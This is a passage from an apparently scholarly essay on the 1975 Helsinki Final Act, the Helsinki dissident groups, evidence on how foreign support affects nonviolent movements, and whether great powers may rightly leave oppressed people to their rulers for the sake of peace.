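A Western government would therefore have broken its word by arming rebels in Poland, but not by taking up the case of a Polish prisoner. Economic sanctions were harder to classify. Principle VI forbids economic coercion meant to subordinate another state's sovereign rights and so "secure advantages". The United States could argue that it gained no such advantage from a measure like the Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974, which tied trade terms to emigration. The passage on broadcasting suited the West, probably more than Moscow liked. The signatories noted that radio broadcasts between their countries were expanding and hoped this would continue, at a time when Soviet transmitters were jamming Radio Liberty, the American-funded station for the Soviet Union.

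Principle VI also applies to states "regardless of their mutual relations", so it binds allies as well as enemies. Its ban on "collective" intervention fits the invasion of Czechoslovakia, which several Warsaw Pact states carried out together. Under Principle II, no consideration can justify the use of force, including a threat to socialism. If the signatories meant what they wrote, these principles ruled out the Brezhnev Doctrine.

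The American conservative James Burnham thought the opposite. According to Sempa's *The Final Act*, a hostile review that shares its title with Morgan's book, Burnham compared Helsinki with Yalta and wrote that Helsinki reinforced the doctrine. Burnham was wrong about the wording, but he had reason to doubt that it would change anything. The declaration left the signatories' existing treaties untouched, including the October 1968 agreement that let Soviet troops stay in Czechoslovakia, and none of those troops left because of Helsinki.

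### Human rights and human contacts

In Principle VII the signatories promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience, religion and belief, and to act in line with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also confirmed "the right of the individual to know and act upon his rights". Moscow could reply that Principle I lets each state determine its own laws. But the signatories had agreed to apply all ten principles equally and to interpret each in the light of the others, so neither non-intervention nor human rights overrode the other. Morgan thinks this left the relation between the two unclear and led to arguments that have never ended. Still, the agreement made a government's treatment of its own citizens a proper subject for other governments to raise.

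The clauses on human contacts are more practical and much more cautious. The signatories promised to "favourably consider" requests to visit relatives abroad, and to deal with requests to join family members permanently "in a positive and humanitarian spirit". They also promised to lower fees for travel documents where necessary, to let people they refused apply again, and not to let an application affect the rights of the applicant or the family. That last promise mattered to Soviet citizens, who often lost their jobs when they asked to leave. The clauses did not create a right to emigrate, and each government kept the power to decide every case.

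The Final Act is not a treaty and provides no court or penalty for violations. Its only provisions for follow-up are at the end, where the signatories agreed to publish the full text, "make it known as widely as possible", and meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how well they had carried it out.

### The charge of betrayal

Hardly anyone in the United States read the Accords this closely in 1975. In May, at a House International Relations Committee hearing (*HIRC hearing on the CSCE*, 1975), members of Congress asked what the conference would mean for the Baltic nations and divided Germany. By July, leaders of Polish, Ukrainian, Hungarian and Baltic organisations were comparing Ford's trip to Helsinki with the Yalta conference. In a sample of letters to the White House, Snyder found 558 against the agreement and 32 in favour. The *Wall Street Journal* headlined its editorial "Jerry, Don't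 Go", and Ronald Reagan said Ford was putting America's stamp of approval on "Russia's enslavement of the captive nations".

Ford made things worse by avoiding the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, whom the Soviet government had expelled the year before. American trade unions invited the president to a banquet in Solzhenitsyn's honour on 30 June, and the State Department advised him to decline for fear of offending Moscow. His press secretary blamed a crowded schedule, but reporters pointed out that Ford had found time for the footballer Pelé. While the White House was reconsidering, Solzhenitsyn called Ford's position on Helsinki a "betrayal of Eastern Europe". In September, Solzhenitsyn wrote *Appeal to Conference of Peoples Enslaved by Communism* (Solzhenitsyn, 1975) at the request of émigrés meeting in Strasbourg to draw attention to their countries.

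People inside the Soviet Union made the same charge at greater risk. The underground Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania called the conference a "game played by the world's powerful" that had left millions bitter and disappointed. Its editors asked what Lithuanian Catholics could expect from an agreement whose full text they had not received in Lithuanian.

In *Text of Remarks at a Meeting With Representatives of Americans* (Ford, 1975), delivered at the White House on 25 July, Ford answered his critics. He argued that the West was promising only what it already practised, while the communist governments were giving the world a "yardstick" for judging them. He said the United States had never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and was not doing so now. He pointed to a sentence in Principle IV that rules out recognising any occupation or acquisition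 of territory by force. On a strict reading, that sentence concerns future attacks on the signatories, which did not include the Baltic states. Principle III also covered every frontier in Europe, including the Soviet frontier that enclosed the three republics. Ford was right that the text did not oblige anyone to recognise the annexation, but it supported his case less than he claimed.

Ford then damaged his own case by dropping the point about the Baltic states from his departure speech. Kissinger thought it would insult the Soviets and insisted that he leave it out, but the press had the text in advance and noticed the omission. The policy of non-recognition did not change, and Ford repeated it the next year in a message to Baltic Americans, now in the Ford Library. In 1983 President Reagan had the American ambassador circulate the United Nations document *Statement issued by the President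 of the United States* (1983), which said that the Soviet Union had incorporated the three countries by force. Non-recognition did not protect Estonians, Latvians and Lithuanians from the Soviet police, but it preserved their legal claim to independence.

### Sonnenfeldt and the 1976 debate

In December 1975 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's adviser on the Soviet Union, told American ambassadors in London that Soviet power in Eastern Europe rested almost entirely on force. The State Department's *Notes of a Meeting of European Chiefs of Mission Conference* (1975) record him calling this relationship "unnatural" and warning that it might one day explode into a world war. He said the United States should encourage an "organic" relationship, in which East Europeans had more autonomy "within the context of a strong Soviet geopolitical influence". He admired János Kádár for achieving something like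 this in Hungary, and asked for restraint in the West because too much zeal could set the process back.

The columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak published parts of these remarks in March 1976, and readers took "organic" to mean that Washington wanted Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union to grow together permanently. According to a press briefing now in the Ford Library, a spokesman refused to release the full record because the discussions were classified. The refusal was a mistake, since the notes are less damaging than the leak. Sonnenfeldt also told the ambassadors that Helsinki "did not recognize Soviet hegemony". He was recommending that the United States limit its support for East Europeans without asking Moscow for anything in return, not reporting a deal with Moscow. One ambassador, Davies, told him that East Europeans resented "being told to be communists" more than their security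 ties with Moscow.

On 6 October 1976 Ford debated Jimmy Carter, his Democratic opponent (Commission on Presidential Debates, *The Second Carter-Ford Presidential Debate*, 1976). Max Frankel of the *New York Times* suggested that at Helsinki the United States had virtually accepted Soviet dominance in Eastern Europe. Ford defended the accords and then declared, "There is no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe." According to Time's *The Blooper Heard Round the World*, Frankel asked in disbelief whether the Russians were not using the region as "their own sphere of influence", and Ford held his ground, calling Yugoslavia, Romania and even Poland independent. Five days later, a State Department memorandum records, he told Kissinger that he would bring in some Americans of East European descent to say that he had made a mistake "but they know what I stand for". Ford, who went on to lose the election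 narrowly, had been trying to say that the United States did not accept Soviet domination.

### The Helsinki groups

Soviet newspapers printed the Final Act in full, as Brezhnev had promised, and presented it as a triumph. Some readers noticed Principle VII. On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others announced in Moscow that they would monitor how well the Soviet government kept its word. Their Moscow Helsinki Group collected accounts from prisoners' families, believers, and people the authorities would not let emigrate. It wrote these up in almost 200 numbered reports and tried to get them to the governments that had signed the Act. Foreign journalists and diplomats carried copies abroad, and Western radio stations read them to Soviet listeners. Similar groups formed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia within a year.

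In January 1977 some 240 Czechs and Slovaks signed Charter 77, which asked their government to respect the rights it had accepted at Helsinki. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media presents the Charter as part of a wave of petitions that followed the accords. Its drafters relied at least as much on two United Nations human rights covenants, which had become binding law in Czechoslovakia in March 1976. The trial of several rock musicians that autumn also brought many of the drafters together. Helsinki gave them an audience abroad, because Western governments now had grounds to raise the Charter.

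Congress created the US Helsinki Commission in June 1976, against the Ford administration's wishes. Representative Millicent Fenwick had met dissidents in Moscow the previous summer and wanted a permanent body to follow up their cases. Most of the members came from Congress, so no secretary of state could quietly drop the subject when he needed something from Moscow. The commission translated the groups' reports and held hearings. Vladimir Bukovsky (1977) told the commission, in *Statement to the U. S. Helsinki Commission*, that the quality of an agreement mattered less than "how far Western countries are ready to insist" on its fulfilment. He knew the value of outside pressure, because Moscow had released him from prison two months earlier in exchange for the leader of Chile's communists.

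### Arrests, Belgrade and Madrid

By the time Bukovsky spoke, the KGB had arrested Orlov and another founder, Alexander Ginzburg. It arrested a third founder, Anatoly Shcharansky, in March. When the Belgrade review meeting opened in October 1977, the American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, named Soviet prisoners in front of the other delegations, which made several American allies uncomfortable. The Soviets and their allies refused to discuss the matter. The meeting ended in March 1978 with a short document that did not mention human rights. Two months later a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five more of internal exile. Solzhenitsyn later listed the camp term among the regime's crimes in Time's *Solzhenitsyn on Communism*.

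About half of the twenty or so people who joined the Moscow group went to prison, camps or exile, and most of the others emigrated. In September 1982 only three remained active and free in the city, and the group dissolved itself after the authorities opened a criminal case against one of them, Sofia Kalistratova, a lawyer in her seventies. The Ukrainian group suffered more. Most of its members went to the camps, and four died in custody in 1984 and 1985. In Czechoslovakia the philosopher Jan Patočka, one of the Charter's first spokesmen, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations, and the playwright Václav Havel was in prison from 1979 to 1983.

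The second review meeting, in Madrid, lasted from November 1980 to September 1983. More Western delegations now named prisoners, and the Soviets sat through the criticism because they did not want to walk out of a process that Brezhnev had called his own and whose ten principles they had copied into their 1977 constitution. In the closing document they accepted new wording on trade unions and religious belief and agreed to further meetings on human rights and human contacts. But by then the Moscow group that had monitored Soviet compliance with the original promises had been gone for a year.

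### The dispute over the "Helsinki effect"

The political scientist Daniel Thomas coined the term "Helsinki effect" in his book *The Helsinki Effect* (2001). He argued that communist governments endorsed human rights to look respectable, but in doing so gave their opponents a standard to organise around and gave Western governments a reason to support those opponents. In his view, this contributed to the fall of communism. Snyder likewise credits the accords with creating an international network of activists that shaped the reforms of the late 1980s and fundamentally altered the division of Europe. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the conference's successor, takes a similar view in *Helsinki Final Act signed twenty years ago today* (1995), though it was writing about its own founding document.

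Preston goes further, arguing that after 1975 Moscow could no longer crush dissent without destroying the whole Helsinki system. His example is Poland, where Soviet troops did not intervene against the Solidarity trade union in 1980 and 1981. This is hard to believe. The KGB crushed the Moscow group in those same years, and the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, yet the Helsinki process survived both. In Poland, the country's own army suppressed Solidarity in December 1981, so Moscow did not have to decide whether to send troops.

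Sceptics point to other causes. Sempa credits Reagan's arms build-up and his support for Solidarity. Jonathan Hunt, who admires Morgan's book, notes in the Diplomatizzando roundtable that the East European governments had borrowed heavily from Western banks and were trapped when interest rates soared around 1980. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *Uncivil Society* (2009) that, outside Poland, communist elites brought down their own system and that organised dissidents were too few to do so. Gottfried Niedhart regards the accords as a catalyst for changes already under way, and asks whether they influenced the rulers of Romania and East Germany at all.

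The effect of the accords is hard to separate from the effect of debt. Morgan's best example of a hard-line government honouring the accords is East Germany, which approved tens of thousands of applications to emigrate in 1984. But West Germany backed large bank loans to East Germany in 1983 and 1984. East German leaders may have let people go because they had signed the Final Act, or because they needed the money. The two probably worked together, since the accords set out what West Germany could reasonably ask for and the loans gave it leverage.

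Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, provides the strongest evidence for both sides. He told the Politburo that the third basket obliged the Soviet Union to stop jamming Western radio. When the meeting on human contacts ended without agreement in 1986, he relaxed travel restrictions anyway. Morgan thinks the accords reinforced Gorbachev's convictions and helped him argue against hardliners. But Morgan concedes that they were "just a piece of paper", that Gorbachev could have ignored them, and that he might well have followed the same policies without them. Morgan claims only that the accords affected the speed and manner of the Soviet collapse. This is a much weaker claim than Thomas's or Snyder's, and it fits the record better.

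Two countries outside the conference fit this narrower view. Albania was the only communist state in Europe that refused to take part, yet its communist government fell within about two years of its neighbours', so a government did not have to sign the accords to fall. China, as Zubok points out, has always resisted the Helsinki principles, and its Communist Party is still in power. Neither country had a leader like Gorbachev, but Albania's rulers saw neighbouring governments fall after he made it clear that Soviet troops would not save them.

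Anatoly Marchenko, one of the eleven founders of the Moscow Helsinki Group, went on hunger strike in August 1986 for the release of all political prisoners. He addressed his appeal to the next Helsinki review meeting, in Vienna, and died in Chistopol prison that December, while the delegates were in session. Gorbachev freed hundreds of political prisoners in 1987.

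## How much difference does an outside ally make?

Outside allies seldom decide whether a movement wins, but they can help it survive and make a ruler hesitate to use force. Most members of the Helsinki groups went to prison or into exile, even though they had friends in Western parliaments, newspapers and radio stations. Training, publicity, and penalties that a ruler can escape by giving way have the best record. Cash and weapons have a more mixed one, and the hope of rescue has sometimes tempted people into revolts they could not win.

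### What an ally can supply

Most obviously, an outside ally can provide the material help a movement needs, such as printing presses, telephones, meeting rooms and money for prisoners' families. *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2021) draws on more than 80 interviews about eight uprisings. In one, a founder of Otpor, the youth movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000, said that donors did not pay people's salaries, which limited competition between civic groups. The money went mostly on offices, equipment and advertising. In Belarus, foreign payments to activists in a similar movement, Zubr, caused jealousy and division.

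Allies can also send in news that the ruler's media suppress and carry out evidence of abuses. Mistakes in this work can be dangerous. Iranian dissidents used a privacy tool called Haystack that malfunctioned and exposed some of them, and in 1956 some Radio Free Europe programmes let Hungarians believe that foreign help was coming.

Refuge saves lives, and exiles often keep working for their cause from abroad. *Gaining Geopolitical Support* (Moss, 2022) shows that backing from host governments, neighbouring states, international institutions and the media shaped what Libyan, Syrian and Yemeni exiles could do during the Arab Spring. An ally can also offer the ruler a safe way out, which makes surrender less frightening.

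Recognition gives a movement standing. The East Timorese leaders Carlos Belo and José Ramos-Horta used their acceptance of the 1996 Nobel Peace Prize to call for a referendum on their country's future. Governments can also refuse to recognize a ruler's authority, as the United States did with Soviet rule in the Baltic states.

Lastly, an ally can give a ruler more to lose from repression. Foreign diplomats who attend a trial let the ruler know that a harsh sentence may have consequences. A Sudanese activist told Chenoweth and Stephan that the embassies' presence at one such trial "sent a clear message to the government". An ally can send a stronger message by imposing sanctions or cutting aid.

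### The boomerang pattern

Activists whose own government will not listen may be able to reach it through foreigners. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this the "boomerang pattern" in their 1998 book *Activists beyond Borders*. E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* explains that local activists blocked by their government take their case to international campaigning organisations, which rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on that government.

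*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) describes a campaign that worked this way. Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, and nearly a third of the indigenous population died. The UN Security Council condemned the invasion, but nobody enforced its resolutions, and Western governments treated the annexation as settled. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in Dili, the capital, and killed more than 200 people. A British film-maker recorded the massacre, and television stations around the world broadcast the footage. Three years later, during a summit in Jakarta, 29 demonstrators climbed into the grounds of the American embassy and refused to leave for twelve days.

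Indonesia allowed a referendum in East Timor in 1999, and almost 80 per cent of voters chose independence. Foreign pressure helped, but it had achieved little until Indonesians forced President Suharto out in 1998, in a largely nonviolent struggle of their own.

A promise of non-interference would block the boomerang pattern. Activists could still inform foreign organisations, but the governments those organisations lobbied would have agreed not to interfere.

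### When repression becomes the cheaper choice

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows how a promise made abroad can change a ruler's decision at home. A ruler facing protests can concede or repress. Conceding costs 5, in lost power. Repression costs 4, in strikes, police wages and public anger. If a foreign ally of the protesters responds, repression costs a further 3. Let *p* be the chance of a response, as the ruler sees it. The expected cost of repression is 4 + 3*p*, and the ruler represses if this is less than the cost of conceding:

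4 + 3*p* < 5
3*p* < 1
*p* < 1/3

If the ruler thinks the ally is as likely as not to respond, the expected loss from repression is 5.5, and the ruler would lose less by conceding. Now suppose the ally promises the ruler's patron that it will stay out, and the ruler believes the promise. With no chance of a response, the expected loss from repression falls to 4, and the ruler sends in the police. A credible promise of non-interference can therefore lead to repression even when nothing has changed inside the country, including the number of protesters and the strength of the police.

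In other conditions the promise makes no difference. If the ruler already put the chance of a response at one in five, repression had an expected loss of 4.6, and the ruler would have chosen it anyway. The size of the response also matters. A response that adds less than 1 to the loss from repression will not change the decision even if it is certain, which is one reason diplomatic protests rarely stop an army.

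The example assumes that the ally punishes only repression. If sanctions will stay in place whatever the ruler does, they make conceding worse for the ruler by 3 as well, and the ruler has no reason to concede.

### What the numbers show

For their 2021 study, Chenoweth and Stephan built a database of 25,265 publicly reported incidents of outside support. They analysed 68 nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence, all but one of which took place between 2000 and 2013. They looked for links between outside support and how many people took part in a campaign, whether it stayed nonviolent, how many people died, whether soldiers and police defected, and whether the campaign succeeded.

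Training was the only kind of support consistently associated with better results. When activists had received more of it in the five years before a campaign, more people joined, fewer died and defections were more likely. Yet training made up only 109 of the incidents, or 0.43 per cent. Financial aid made up 82 per cent, much of it official aid to governments for developing civil society. The only statistically significant association for direct funding of movements was with lower participation. Support for armed groups had the worst results, and no nonviolent campaign in the study succeeded while outsiders were also supporting armed groups.

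These are correlations, and donors may prefer movements that are already winning. Training that came before a campaign is less open to this objection, since donors could not be sure a campaign would follow. The database also weights every incident equally, whether a large grant or a public appeal, and leaves out help that stayed secret.

More important for spheres of influence, Chenoweth and Stephan's results may not hold where a rival great power backs the ruler. They favored the period from 2000 to 2013 partly because the United States then had no equal, so they did not have to account for a contest between two superpowers. They do report that Russian and Iranian support helped Bashar al-Assad survive sanctions and suppress the Syrian uprising.

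The 2008 article covers a longer period, comparing 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Open military or economic aid from a foreign state had no significant effect on whether nonviolent campaigns succeeded. It nearly tripled the chances of success for violent ones, although that estimate is significant only at the loosest conventional level. The results for international sanctions were similar. Defection by the security forces mattered most to nonviolent campaigns, making success 46 times more likely.

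Stephan and Chenoweth also found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded less often during the Cold War than before or after it. This is consistent with superpower rivalry making rulers more secure, but many other things changed in 1949 and 1991.

*Regime Type of Foreign Supporters of Resistance Movements* (2024) examines how rulers choose between concession and force. In campaigns from 1981 to 2013, governments were less likely to use violence against movements that foreign democracies supported. This fits the threshold example, in which the ruler fears what the ally may do. Democracies may also choose to support movements whose rulers are less brutal to begin with. The study's theory includes this possibility, and holds that rulers know democracies are selective.

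According to *Into the Fray*, governments are unlikely to sponsor a foreign nonviolent campaign if this would endanger a strategic partnership with the regime it opposes, so the dominant power's partners will seldom help people inside its sphere. Its rival has the least to lose in its relations with that power and is often the most likely to help. If the rival promises to stay out, those people often lose their most likely ally.

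Private allies cannot always make up for the loss of state support. A study by Marina Petrova, summarised in Peace Science Digest, compared support from foreign states with support from diasporas (emigrants and their descendants) in 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006. Militant groups were more likely to take up nonviolent methods if a diaspora supported them, whereas support from states made no difference. But exiles need a host government that lets them organise, as Moss's work on the Arab Spring shows, and a host that had promised non-interference might restrain them.

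Covert action has a poor record even by its sponsors' standards. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* catalogues American attempts to replace foreign governments during the Cold War, including assassination plots, coups and secret aid to dissidents. War on the Rocks (2019) reports that her dataset contains 64 covert cases between 1947 and 1989, and that these failed "more than 60 percent of the time" and mostly did not stay secret. Success here means that Washington got the government it wanted. The 1954 coup in Guatemala succeeded in that sense, but Guatemalans lost a land reform and an elected president.

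### The hope of rescue

The political scientist Alan Kuperman thinks that the prospect of outside help can get people killed. In economics, "moral hazard" means that protection against a risk encourages people to take it, as when a driver with theft insurance parks on a less secure street. Kuperman's *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) applies the idea to armed rebellion. A vulnerable group starts a rebellion it would otherwise have thought suicidal, because it expects foreigners to step in if the state attacks its civilians. The state retaliates, and rescue comes too late or not at all. In the worst version, rebels provoke the retaliation to draw the foreigners in.

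Kuperman points out that few groups rebel, even among those that suffer discrimination. In one count from 1995, only 22 of 268 disadvantaged groups were fighting a sizeable rebellion. But victims of mass killing have often challenged the state first. They did so in 30 of 44 episodes between 1943 and 1988, according to another count he cites. This does not make them responsible for the killing, and it does not show that they were counting on foreign help. For evidence that they were, he relies on the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo in the 1990s. He grants that intervention has saved thousands of lives and that the prospect of it may have prevented some violence.

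One difficulty for the theory is that the ruler can also anticipate intervention. If the chance of intervention is high enough to encourage a revolt, it should also encourage the ruler to offer better terms. Kuperman suggests several reasons why it might not, including wishful thinking on both sides and a ruler's wish to make an example of one group to deter others. A simpler reason follows from the threshold example. Even if both sides correctly put the chance of intervention at 30 per cent, the ruler will repress, while desperate people may think that chance justifies the risk of revolt.

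*Interventions and Conflict Incentives* (2009) makes the opposite objection, that failing to intervene can also lead to conflict, because nothing deters the state. It calls this "insufficient deterrence" and suggests that the best policy may be to intervene at random, since certainty about whether intervention will come encourages one side or the other to fight. Even if this works in theory, any government would struggle to explain it to the people it didn't help.

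Allies can also attach conditions to their help. *Why R2P Backfires* proposes, as its first reform, that outsiders should not intervene in ways that benefit rebels unless the state has targeted civilians. This would discourage reckless revolts, but it would not stop rebels who set out to provoke attacks on civilians.

Moral hazard is the best practical argument for a clear promise to stay out, because people who know that nobody is coming to help can plan accordingly. Békés wished that Washington had told Hungarians this in the summer of 1956. But the ruler also hears the promise, which removes whatever fear of a foreign response was restraining the police. False hope is also most dangerous when people expect soldiers, and a movement that receives printing ink has much less reason to expect them.

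### Poland after martial law

On 13 December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski, Poland's leader, imposed martial law to crush Solidarity, a trade union with nearly ten million members. His forces interned thousands of people and shot dead nine striking miners at the Wujek colliery. The United States had learned of the plans from Ryszard Kukliński, a Polish colonel and CIA spy whom the agency had smuggled out of the country a month earlier, but gave no public warning. Jaruzelski later said he took this silence for acceptance. The excuse was convenient for him, but a ruler trying to predict the foreign response could reasonably have read the silence that way.

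Ten days after Jaruzelski declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan suspended government food shipments, export credit insurance, Polish airline flights and fishing rights in American waters. The United States also blocked Poland's entry to the International Monetary Fund, and it stopped applying normal tariffs to Polish goods in October 1982, after the regime formally dissolved Solidarity. Reagan said he would lift the sanctions if Jaruzelski ended martial law, released political prisoners and resumed talks with the union and the Catholic Church. The Polish government later estimated its losses at $15 billion, though it had reason to inflate the figure. Ordinary Poles bore part of the cost, and in December 1983 Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, asked the United States to lift the sanctions.

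The regime met the conditions slowly. It ended martial law in July 1983, released hundreds of prisoners in 1984 and then arrested more people. In September 1986 it freed almost all the remaining political prisoners, and Reagan lifted the last sanctions the following February. Poland owed Western creditors more than $30 billion by then and badly wanted new loans, so the sanctions probably did help to free the prisoners. Mikhail Gorbachev was also in power in Moscow, and his government had no objection.

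Foreign money kept Solidarity going while it was banned. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, raised about $300,000. Published estimates of the CIA's spending run from about $10 million to just under $20 million over the decade, and the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress funds, gave roughly another $10 million. The total came to two or three dollars for each of the union's former members. Much of it paid for printing equipment, paper and radios. A good deal passed through Solidarity's own office in Brussels, so Poles had a large say in how to use it.

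Gregory Domber argues in *Empowering Revolution* (2014) that American support strengthened the moderate part of the opposition around Wałęsa. He credits a network of émigrés and trade unionists with helping the movement survive. Aid on this scale could not have created Solidarity or brought down the government. Strikes in 1988 forced Jaruzelski to negotiate, and Gorbachev let him do so. But the strikers had a national organisation and a leader ready to speak for them, and outside help was one reason both had lasted. Solidarity won almost every seat it could contest in the election of June 1989.

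### Soviet Jews and the Jackson-Vanik amendment

In August 1972 the Soviet government imposed a tax on educated emigrants that could amount to several years' pay. It fell mainly on Jews, who made up a large share of those trying to leave. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with a trade bill amendment that denied normal tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration, unless the president granted a waiver. Moscow stopped collecting the tax in the spring of 1973, while Congress was still considering the bill. That September the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov publicly urged Congress to pass the amendment. President Ford signed the bill in January 1975, and within days Moscow rejected the trade agreement that went with it.

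The number of Jews leaving the Soviet Union each year, in rounded and commonly cited figures, rose and fell sharply:

| Year | Emigrants | Year | Emigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,000 | 1980 | 21,000 |
| 1971 | 13,000 | 1981 | 9,000 |
| 1972 | 32,000 | 1982 | 2,700 |
| 1973 | 35,000 | 1983 | 1,300 |
| 1974 | 21,000 | 1984 | 900 |
| 1975 | 13,000 | 1985 | 1,100 |
| 1976 | 14,000 | 1986 | 900 |
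| 1977 | 17,000 | 1987 | 8,000 |
| 1978 | 29,000 | 1988 | 19,000 |
| 1979 | 51,000 | 1989 | 71,000 |

Henry Kissinger argued that his private diplomacy had raised Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union from a few hundred in 1968 to 35,000 in 1973, and that the Jackson-Vanik amendment ruined this by publicly humiliating the Soviet government over a favour it had been granting quietly. The fall in emigration in 1974 and 1975 seems to support him, although the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 had also made some Jews less eager to move to Israel. Supporters of the amendment reply that the threat of it was enough to end the Soviet tax on educated emigrants, and that emigration reached a new peak in 1979 with the law in force.

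The law alone cannot explain the swings in emigration. The Soviet Union received no waiver until December 1990, so the penalty hardly changed between 1975 and 1989, while emigration varied between 900 and 71,000 people a year. Moscow's hopes of gaining something from Washington did change. In 1978 and 1979 it wanted the Senate to approve an arms-control treaty and still hoped for better trade terms. After the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, those hopes collapsed and Moscow issued far fewer exit permits. Emigration recovered under Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and was also relaxing controls for his own reasons.

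Romania is a clearer test, because it already had normal tariffs under a waiver and could lose them. In late 1982 Nicolae Ceaușescu imposed an education tax much like the Soviet one. Reagan announced in March 1983 that he would withdraw the normal tariffs, and Ceaușescu dropped the tax within months, though his rule remained as harsh as before. The threat worked because Reagan asked for one specific thing and Ceaușescu could keep his trade by granting it.

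About a quarter of a million Jews left the Soviet Union between 1970 and 1981. Outside pressure probably helped many of them, though nobody can say how many would have left without it. Letting a minority go threatened Soviet rule far less than free elections would have. Most Soviet citizens had no prospect of leaving and gained little from the Jackson-Vanik amendment.

### The American cuts of 2025

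In January 2025 President Trump froze almost all American foreign aid. By March his administration had cancelled 83 per cent of the US Agency for International Development's programmes, and it closed the agency that summer. Rights groups, independent newspapers and election monitors in many countries lost grants at short notice. The National Endowment for Democracy, which had helped Solidarity, lost access to its money for a time and sued the government. Radio Free Asia, which broadcast to China, North Korea and other tightly censored countries, stopped producing news at the end of October.

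The clearest early figures come from a UN Women survey, published in May 2025, of 411 women's organisations in 44 countries in crisis. Cuts in foreign aid had affected 90 per cent of them, just over half had suspended programmes, and 47 per cent expected to close within six months if funding did not recover. The United States was not responsible for all of this, because other governments were also cutting aid. Some organisations that expected to close may still find another donor. Many of the groups provided shelter or medical care and did not oppose any government.

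These figures measure harm to organisations, not whether rulers then became more repressive. The cuts offer an unusual chance to study that second question, because the freeze hit strong and weak groups together, whereas donors may ordinarily pick movements with good prospects. Researchers can compare countries that relied heavily on American money with similar countries that did not, but their records will be poorer because some of the groups that lost funding had been documenting arrests and abuses.

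## Can it be right to leave people to their rulers for the sake of peace?

A government can be right to stand by while another power crushes a revolt, if sending help might start a nuclear war. That risk is a much weaker reason to withhold a radio programme, a printing press or a visa. Some philosophers also defend staying out by arguing that people keep their freedom only if they have won it themselves. This argument mostly fails inside a sphere of influence, because the dominant power is already interfering there.

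### The danger of war

The argument for mutual non-interference depends on three premises: a war between great powers would be worse than continued oppression in their spheres, supporting each other's dissidents makes such a war more likely, and a mutual promise not to do so makes it less likely. The political scientist David Hendrickson, in *In Defense of Realism* (1997), accepts something close to all three. He writes that recognising spheres of influence is one of the diplomatic devices "indispensable if war is to be avoided".

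The first premise is hard to dispute if the war is nuclear and the oppression is ordinary. Hungarians and Czechs lived where both alliances expected to fight, so they had their own reasons to want peace. But oppression can kill as many people as a war. The famine that followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of Chinese in peacetime.

Even if war would be worse than leaving people to their rulers, a government deciding whether to help them has to ask how much its help would raise the risk of war. Suppose, to use a made-up figure, that a war would kill 100 million people.

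| Kind of help | Added chance of war | Expected deaths from war |
|---|---|---|
| Sending troops | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Arming rebels | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Broadcasting news | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

On these figures, sending troops would be worthwhile only if it did as much good as saving a million lives. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the 1956 uprising. Decades of dictatorship also harm the people who survive them, and counting that harm could justify much more risk. But broadcasting would be worthwhile if it did as much good as saving two lives. The horror of war therefore supports withholding troops but not broadcasts.

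The second premise, that support for dissidents makes war more likely, is the weakest when applied to milder forms of help such as broadcasting, although we cannot refute it from history. American-funded stations broadcast to the Soviet bloc for about forty years without causing a war. But if the broadcasts had carried a 1 per cent risk of war each year, the chance of forty peaceful years would still have been 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent.

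Better evidence comes from how Soviet leaders responded. They jammed the broadcasts and arrested dissidents, which was far cheaper and safer for them than a war. They could not have dealt with foreign troops so easily. Bunk's *U.S. Deliberation During Hungary’s 1956 Uprising Offers Lessons on Restraint* describes fear of military and possibly nuclear escalation as central to American thinking in 1956, but nobody seriously feared that taking in Hungarian refugees would start a war. Still, one kind of help can lead to another. Soviet support for Castro began with sugar purchases and arms, and within three years there were nuclear missiles in Cuba.

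The third premise, that a mutual promise makes war less likely, could be true because each side would know what the other regards as an attack. But a promise could also make war more likely. A ruler who expects no foreign response has less reason to avoid violence, and a revolt can spread across a border. If one side discovers that the other has secretly interfered, it will see a betrayal as well as a provocation. Hendrickson describes an old quarrel over whether early resistance prevents wider wars. Those who think it does compare aggression to a prairie fire that spreads unless it is put out quickly, while their opponents compare war to a forest fire that has to burn itself out. He favours the second view but calls the issue "a matter of informed speculation rather than scientific proof".

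Rivals can also make war less likely without abandoning anyone. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link for emergencies, and the signatories of the Helsinki Final Act agreed to give notice of large military manoeuvres. If measures like these remove most of the danger, promising to keep quiet about political prisoners adds little safety.

Avoiding war is therefore a strong reason not to use armed force, and often a strong reason not to launch covert attacks or arm rebels. It gives little reason to end criticism, news, asylum or modest grants to peaceful groups. Sanctions also carry a fairly low risk of war but, as Hendrickson points out, they harm civilians before soldiers.

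### Freedom won by one's own efforts

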